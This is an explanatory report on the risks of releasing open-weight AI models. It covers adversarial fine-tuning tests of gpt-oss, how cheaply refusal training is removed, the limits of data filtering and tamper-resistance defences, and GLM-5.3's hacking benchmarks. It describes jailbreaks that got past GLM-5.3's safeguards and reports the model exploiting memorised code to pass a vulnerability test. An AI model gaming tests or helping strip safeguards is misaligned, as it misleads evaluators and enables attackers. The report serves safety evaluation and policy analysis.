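**Biology.** The researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist biology questions. They also had o3 insert mistakes into laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. They then ran four main tests:

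| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
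| TroubleshootingBench | Work out why an unpublished protocol failed | Set by 12 PhD biologists | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts on Gryphon Free Response but lower on ProtocolQA. The released version scored about zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. In four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

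Zhang reports that o3 scored 1.2 points higher than gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge, a gap so small that it hardly matters which model led. Zhang also notes that the best models came within five points of the experts. So gpt-oss added little to what other models could already do, but it was close to expert level on that test.

**Hacking.** The researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of these and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where every model scored 0% unless it got hints.

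Other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points. Allowing more attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk detection. In most failures, the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon. These problems have little to do with hacking knowledge, and better general training might fix them in a later model.

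### What the results support

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. In the ICLR conference version (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

OpenAI gave the malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the other open-weight models, so the other models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. The comparison would therefore make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

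The comparison with o3 in biology could instead understate the added danger. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. This corresponds to the last row of the baseline table, which assumes that safeguards never work. If o3's safeguards stopped some attackers, a similar model without safeguards would add more danger than the scores suggest. The comparison with existing open-weight models is therefore more important. In that comparison, gpt-oss had only two clear leads, one on TroubleshootingBench and one of a few points over DeepSeek's model in SecureBio's tests.

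The baseline also changed during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so its results don't include them. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun treating another of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A comparison with ChatGPT Agent would have shown how far gpt-oss was from a model that OpenAI considered dangerous.

A bigger uncertainty is how test scores relate to harm. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack, and nobody knows how many more attacks would follow from a three-point rise in a score. The study gives good evidence that gpt-oss was about as capable as models people could already use. It is reasonable to infer "limited" harm from that, but the researchers did not measure harm.

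They warned against relying on marginal risk alone and said developers should also watch the absolute risk, because a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to the High level or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Who checked OpenAI's work

OpenAI reported that its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it was preparing to launch the model.

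Outsiders influenced the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six of the 17 highly urgent and believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. One of the six was to check the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly. Scores had already passed the baselines in three of four biology evaluations, so METR thought ProtocolQA could largely decide whether a model counted as High.

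The review covered only the method, and the decision to release the model remained OpenAI's. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its fine-tuned version because people could misuse them. Outsiders can check the results by downloading gpt-oss and repeating the training, but they would need a large budget and their own version of OpenAI's training methods.

Still, OpenAI went further than its competitors. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

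### How rare such testing is

The research organisation RAND published a wider review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), on 4 May 2026. It examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four "proportional evaluation" standards, PE1 to PE4, for the risks specific to open weights, which the usual evaluations neglect because they were designed for closed models. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

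This finding is about how developers tested their models. A model may be harmless even if its developer met none of the standards, and a developer that met all four could still find that its model is dangerous. But for most of these families, the evaluations could not show how much risk the release added. Casper helped write both this review and the paper that singled out gpt-oss, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

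Developers who report no worst-case tests aren't necessarily hiding bad results. The tests are expensive, and many developers may never have run them.

There is also no agreed way to run worst-case tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering. Casper and colleagues note that most research deals with fine-tuning, although attackers could also delete some of a model's weights or merge it with another model. Small choices, such as how fast to train, can change the result. Even so, Tse and colleagues want developers to treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release, a standard that would apply to Z.ai's own models.

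## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Some safeguards run on the developer's computers, so they don't cover a copy of the model that someone downloads and runs elsewhere. Others, such as trained refusals, are part of the weights and come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can try to train them away, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After the weights are public |
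|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, monitoring, bans | Developer's service | Covers only people who still use that service |
| Filters on requests and answers | Software around the model | Users can switch it off |
| Withdrawal and later fixes | Developer's service | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Refusal training | The weights | Comes with the file, but more training can remove it |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Comes with the file, but users can try to teach or supply what is missing |

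### Safeguards that need control of access

A filter is a separate program that reads a model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that looks harmful. Developers can publish one alongside the weights, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done. Filters help businesses that want a safe product, but Casper and colleagues call them "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model.

The clearest difference between closed and open-weight models is that a developer can withdraw a closed one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask websites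 to remove the old one, but that would only make the old one harder to find.

### Why refusal training comes off cheaply

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then use far fewer examples to train it to refuse harmful requests. This short second stage changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the second stage. A company can also weaken the refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents.

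In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing answers. They counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth, since an attacker has little use for a model that answers everything badly. Even so, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, but early tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results.

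Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one update to the weights) may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Z.ai's newest model is far larger, and the House committees estimated that stripping its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. Only one person has to pay, because everyone else can download the result. Thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already circulating.

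### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets only what the model already knows. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and UK AISI therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). They used a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

The researchers' strictest filter deleted every training document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters. The models trained on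 filtered data did much worse on tests of the target subject and about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what earlier defences, added after pretraining, had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those earlier defences.

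O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one might need rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

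A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on the marginal risk. An attacker who can find the right paper with a search engine can read it without the model, so the model may add little. But experts search better than beginners, and a model that knows the subject may likewise search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

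Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, where the facts come from a fairly small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, the ability that caused the alarm about GLM-5.3, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs already do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what companies had published about their filtering and found no precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurately labelling harmful text across a huge dataset as a critical difficulty, and any harmful text the filter misses stays in the training data.

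### The retest of *Deep Ignorance*

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one filtered and one not. They trained both on some of the biology questions and tested them on others. After 293 steps, the unfiltered model got 60% of the new questions right and the filtered one 45%. But an adjustment that took little compute and left the filtered model's initial answers unchanged raised its score after training to 54%. On the questions used in training, it matched the unfiltered model. A similar adjustment to the unfiltered model slowed its learning, and it ended at 43%, below the unadjusted filtered model.

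Some of the resistance in this test therefore came from how the weights were arranged, which affects how quickly a model learns, and not from the information the model contained. Rosati and colleagues also proved that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, by constructing a simple model that contains no information about the target but recovers it in one step.

They go further and suggest that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect". Their experiment is too small to establish that, with only three runs per model and far fewer steps than the original study. The adjusted filtered model was also still six points behind on new questions, although a gap that size could be chance. *Deep Ignorance* remains good evidence that filtering reduces what a model knows at release, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is hard for an attacker to restore.

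### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make the finished model resist hostile training. Some methods aim to stop the model from learning from harmful examples. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against an attacker who keeps training the model. They applied each defence to four open-weight models and continued the same hostile training for three passes through the data at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average rise of 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. In the harshest test of one model, Llama 3.1, the defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

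However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. But the defender has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then study it and decide how long to train. Some defences fail even when the attacker does no fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attackers' success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96% with simpler methods that were already well known.

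A more promising approach builds in resistance during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones. At intervals during pretraining, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. With filtering alone, a model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens. With this suppression step added, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The ratio was only 3 for their smallest model, so the method may work better as models grow.

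But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of twenty novels, and about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. A twentyfold increase in a very small amount of training can still leave a small amount. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured recovery differently.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open weights. They also checked the technical reports of ten of the most-downloaded language models of 2025, all from different developers, for any mention of each kind of safeguard.

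| Area | What remains unsolved | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (3 problems) | Which dangers filtering works for; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data | 6 of 10 |
| Resistance to tampering (3) | How to remove knowledge durably; how to plant false beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model using harmful material it looks up | 0 |
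| Tests under tampering (4) | How to set common standards; which changes to include in a worst case; how to choose attacks and defences to test; how to test thousands of models | 1 |
| Staged release (3) | How to protect part of a model when users hold the rest; how to make such a split fast and cheap; whether special hardware or encryption is practical | 0 |
| Tracing models (3) | How to make watermarks last; how to work out which model came from which; how to prove how a developer trained a model | 0 |

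A developer may use a safeguard without reporting it, so the last column measures only disclosure. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can at most make this difficult, and they consider it unclear whether developers can make it difficult enough to matter.

### Closed safeguards fail too

People jailbreak closed models too. Unless closed models' safeguards hardly work at all, how much difference publishing the weights makes depends on how long safeguard failures last in open-weight models compared with closed ones.

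As an invented example, suppose attackers find five serious jailbreaks for a closed model in a year, and the developer notices and blocks each one after two weeks. The model is open to misuse for at most ten weeks of that year. If someone removes the refusals from an equally capable open-weight model in its first week, that model is open to misuse for the other 51 weeks and every year after that. But the closed model's advantage depends on the developer noticing jailbreaks. A single one that it misses could work all year, and outsiders can seldom check how many it has missed. Blocking a jailbreak also can't delete answers that an attacker has already saved.

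A permanent safeguard failure may matter less over time. Software companies can fix the flaws that an old model can find, and attackers will move on to better models. This is less reassuring in biology, where a software update can't protect people from a disease.

Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. Both defenders and attackers can avoid such refusals if they can run a model without anyone's permission.

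### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back until 28 August. The research firm SemiAnalysis noted that customers could already use the model through Z.ai's API and coding products. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected launch partners would get access first and that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai said it had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

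While Z.ai had the only copy, it could enforce all of these measures. It could watch how people used the model, retrain it, or cancel the release. Partners also had time to look for flaws in their own software. Once the weights were public, the screening, monitoring and identity checks applied only to people who chose to use Z.ai's service. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

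Z.ai gave the approximate release date before it had finished the tests, which suggests that it meant to use the delay more to strengthen the safeguards than to decide whether to publish. Two weeks is also little time to fix the vulnerabilities its models had found. By Z.ai's count, there were 2,436 in 269 software projects, and each project has to write fixes and get its users to install them. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later found that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards in the published model (Fasano and colleagues).

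Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release of weights. His organisation wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so he is not neutral, but one earlier example would prove him wrong. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking.

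Z.ai kept one legal control. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence lets people fine-tune GLM-5.3 and use it commercially, but organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering it to others as a service. Large cloud companies have reason to comply because Z.ai can identify and sue them, but the requirement does not apply to a small criminal group running its own copy.

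## How much do the strongest open-weight models help attackers?

A criminal group can run its own copy of GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission, but this matters only if the model is good at breaking into computers. Between July and October 2026, Z.ai, Anthropic, the security firm Irregular and government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan tested GLM-5.3 or the open-weight models that came out shortly before it. Most of these testers benefit from a high score, because it advertises Z.ai's model, supports Anthropic's case for closed weights and brings business to security firms. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and whether someone else can repeat the test matters more.

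### From a flaw to a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Building the exploit is often harder than finding the vulnerability. An attacker targeting a web browser might first make it crash, then find a way to read and change memory that should be out of reach, and then control which instruction runs next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code they like in the browser. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's biggest concern about Mythos Preview was that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

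Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on three benchmarks for these skills:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model must do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Trigger a known flaw in real software | Share of tasks completed |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Build the most powerful exploit it can from a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | Average progress through the stages |
| ExploitGym | 869 | Build a working attack within a time limit | Number of tasks completed |

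On CyberGym, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. The difference is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, small enough to be chance. All eight models in Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 scored between 77% and 85%, although they differ greatly in how well they build attacks. For example, GLM-5.2 is 7 points behind GLM-5.3 on CyberGym but 30 points behind on ExploitBench. The research group Epoch AI describes a similar problem in early comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks were already close to the maximum, so a large gap between the two models became visible only later, on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

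A high CyberGym score also doesn't mean that a model is good at discovering new flaws. The software firm noze points out that the paper introducing the benchmark reports 759 crashes, from which people confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

GLM-5.3 was behind Mythos 5 on the harder benchmarks. Z.ai reported that its model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai published these results alongside its CyberGym record.

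### Did Z.ai exaggerate?

Z.ai had a strong reason to report good scores. KrASIA reported that by late June the company's shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. But outsiders could repeat Z.ai's tests, as government testers did.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American agency ran the model on its own servers. It then tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, in a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The news site 日本時事新聞 described them in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which also gives the score that CAISI measured for GLM-5.3. All of them used ExploitBench:

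| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 report | 21% | – | – | 38% | 57% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24% | 32% | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | 24% | 32% | 54% | 40% | – |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3 report | – | – | about 61% | – | – |
| Japan's institute | 21% | – | 52% | 33% | – |

The number of attempts affects these scores. Z.ai ran each task three times and counted every stage that GLM-5.3 reached in any run. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task in its GLM-5.3 test, while the Japanese institute generally allowed only one. More attempts can only help, so the Japanese institute's 52% from one attempt suggests that Z.ai did not inflate its 54%. CAISI's score was higher than Z.ai's.

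Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 almost exactly match those of the British and American testers, but they may not be independent confirmation. Z.ai's notes describe running the benchmark only on GLM-5.3, so Z.ai may have taken the other scores from someone else.

Z.ai's claims about general programming held up less well. It placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming benchmark that CAISI created.

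### Why 54% and 12% can both be right

In September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The 12% isn't directly comparable with Z.ai's 54%, which is the average progress towards a complete exploit, with credit for partial success. Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

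In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, or 52%, but only seven of the 41 tasks, or 17%, ended in arbitrary code execution. It reached at least the middle of five levels of severity in 31 tasks and the top level in eight. The difference is proportionally bigger for Kimi K3, which averaged 32% in the British and American test but did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks. Z.ai's own ExploitGym result, which counts only completed tasks, works out at 12% after two hours and 15% after six.

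The rate of complete exploits is the better measure of how much a model helps beginners, who have little use for an unfinished one. Average progress toward an exploit also matters for professionals, who might be able to finish the work themselves.

Attackers can also retry, which raises their chance of success above the 12% rate for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because some flaws are much harder than others and repeated attempts at those would keep failing. Attempts are fairly cheap. The Japanese institute estimated that running all 41 tasks once cost about $679 in usage fees, or $97 for each case of arbitrary code execution. The whole test took about 74 hours of computing time.

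### What the release added

Kimi K3 is a better baseline than Mythos 5 for the marginal risk of GLM-5.3, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Kimi K3's weights came out a month before GLM-5.3's, and it was the strongest other open-weight model these institutes tested. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 scored between 52% and 61%. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the tasks and GLM-5.3 on seven, although different institutes ran the two tests. This is a much clearer jump than OpenAI found when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models in 2025.

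GLM-5.3 also seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April. Anthropic's test supports this, and so do CAISI's scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and about 61% for GLM-5.3, if CAISI scored both models the same way. The newest closed models were further ahead. In the July tests, the most capable American models achieved arbitrary code execution in an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

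Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from the later stages of training. In the model card, Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. So Z.ai intended some improvement, even if the size was a surprise. Other groups with enough money and expertise could try similar training on weights that are already public.

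### When a bad test looks like a safe model

In a more reassuring report published on 2 October, the Japanese institute had compared GLM-5.2 with two Claude models and concluded that the ability to build advanced exploits had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran the same test on GLM-5.3, which scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80.

The institute checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it built in those tasks would not have been scored. The institute then changed three settings, which controlled whether the model received its own earlier reasoning at each step and whether the software explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. With the new settings, GLM-5.3 submitted work in every task and scored 8.34, almost 14 times its earlier score. GLM-5.2's score rose only to 3.37.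 Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it could not tell how much each had contributed.

As the institute itself points out, a low score from a single setup is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because attackers can adjust their software until the model works well. The institute's October result is more persuasive than another warning from a competitor would be, because it weakened a conclusion the institute had published four weeks earlier.

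The comparison with Claude is less certain. The institute reported 33% for Opus 4.8 but did not rerun the test with the new settings, and CAISI measured 38%. Both figures are well below GLM-5.3's score.

### Skill or memory?

All the flaws in ExploitBench were already public, as were their fixes and, in some cases, attacks that used them. This material may have been in GLM-5.3's training data. The Japanese institute could not determine whether the model worked out its exploits or reproduced parts of them from that data.

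Irregular found direct signs of memory in a different test, in which it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The remembered code gave an early clue in some of these runs and only supported something the model had already found in others. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

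A model that has memorised the original program can compare it with the altered one and identify what has changed. This comparison won't reveal a flaw that was already in the original, so such a test can exaggerate how well a model finds new vulnerabilities. Memorisation is a less serious problem for ExploitBench because many organisations are slow to install updates, and a memorised exploit for a known flaw works on their computers as well as a new one.

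The scoring software in the Japanese test executed the exploits and checked their effect, but it ran V8 on its own. In a complete browser, a barrier called a "sandbox" separates V8 from the rest of the computer. An attacker who controlled V8 would still have to get past the sandbox to take over the machine.

### Attacks on whole networks

An intruder in a company's network has to find a route from one machine to the next and recover when something fails. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models can do this in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

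The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. They also listed the simulation's limitations: no people or software defend it, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately built in a route to the end.

Defenders could make a big difference to an attack with so many steps. If they had a 5% chance of noticing each step, an attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed only about 19% of the time. At 10% per step, that would fall to about 3%. These figures are invented and assume that every step is equally easy to notice, whereas real attackers would look for quieter routes. The Decoder reported that UK AISI is building harder tests with active defences. But some small businesses have nobody watching their networks, so the existing simulation may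 be fairly realistic for them.

Irregular based its 13 attack scenarios on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. It used access to one application to reach internal services, found alternative connections through the network and coordinated several machines to get the target data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the two sets of tests were not identical. Under the "at least once" standard, a model that succeeds once in many attempts counts the same as one that succeeds every time. That standard suits attacks that criminals can easily repeat better than attacks where one mistake alerts the victim.

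### How the models responded to harmful requests

CAISI sent 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which had no openly malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks either, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

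Refusing all such tasks would hinder security researchers, who build exploits to show that a flaw is serious. A researcher's request can look the same as a criminal's. Companies with closed models can try to tell the two apart by checking customers' identities.

Anthropic tried to get GLM-5.3 to help with simulated attacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Outsiders can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests, and the results from CAISI and Irregular make those findings believable. The comparison with Claude deserves more caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, and Claude's safeguards may already have been built to resist these techniques.

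Fasano and colleagues also blamed GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards" for making criminals much better equipped to hack. That probably overstates the role of the safeguards. Even if GLM-5.3 had resisted all of Anthropic's prompts, an attacker could still have cheaply trained the refusals away. The bigger cause is that Z.ai published a model with these abilities. Weak refusals mainly help people who can't alter the model themselves and haven't found an altered copy.

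### Findings that come from the same source

The House committees' November report also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, but it took the comparison from Anthropic, so it isn't a second test. Similarly, SC Media based its August article about GLM-5.3 on a report in The Register, and the performance figures came from Z.ai.

Headlines can also claim more than the underlying tests support. SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its full title that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". The article's independent evidence was a test by the security company Semgrep that covered one kind of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to open a given record. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, while Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code scored between 32% and 37%. The claim that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos came from Z.ai,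 and the article itself warned that GLM-5.2 was still behind the leading models more generally.

In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivaling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks, at roughly half the running cost. CAISI later tested the models on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38% and GPT-5.5 41%.

Not counting repeated reports of the same results, five testers measured how well GLM-5.3 attacks: Z.ai, CAISI, the Japanese institute, Anthropic and Irregular. The first three relied on ExploitBench, so any weakness in that benchmark affects all three results. Irregular's scenarios are a different kind of evidence, and they show the largest gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models.

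### What attackers and defenders have done

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that tests of single skills miss the main danger. He thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but private AI agents could help with many tasks. One criminal could manage a team of agents that break into networks, stay hidden there and spread to other machines.

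Saxe points to two campaigns of this kind that Anthropic has documented, one of which was espionage. The attackers used Claude in both, so closed weights did not prevent the misuse. But Anthropic could see it, because every request passed through its computers. Nobody can monitor private copies of GLM-5.3 in this way, so the small number of known attacks with open-weight models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

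Investigators can still find traces on the victims' machines. The Japanese institute mentions reports that attackers installed an open-weight model in hijacked cloud accounts. This could also spare them the cost of expensive hardware, because the account's owner pays for the computing. The reports show that criminals use these models, but not whether an attack would have failed without one.

Defenders have used open-weight models too. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because American models had refused to help. This is a benefit of published weights, although a company with closed models might have provided the same help if it had already vetted Hugging Face's security team.

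Z.ai's search for vulnerabilities is a weaker argument for releasing the weights. Of the 2,436 vulnerabilities it reported, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Fixing them would make a lot of software safer. But Z.ai ran the search while it still had the only copy of the weights, so it could have found and reported these vulnerabilities without a release. Releasing the weights does let other people run their own searches, on private code as well as public.

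The Japanese institute also suggests that security teams could prioritize flaws that a public model has exploited. They would first check whether they use the affected software, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether they have already installed the fix. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better decisions.

### What would show a net effect

To measure how much GLM-5.3 helps attackers, a study could compare newly disclosed flaws that the model can exploit with those that only restricted closed models can. Counting attacks before and after 28 August, when Z.ai published the model's weights, would not be enough, because closed models also improved during that time and criminals change their methods for other reasons.

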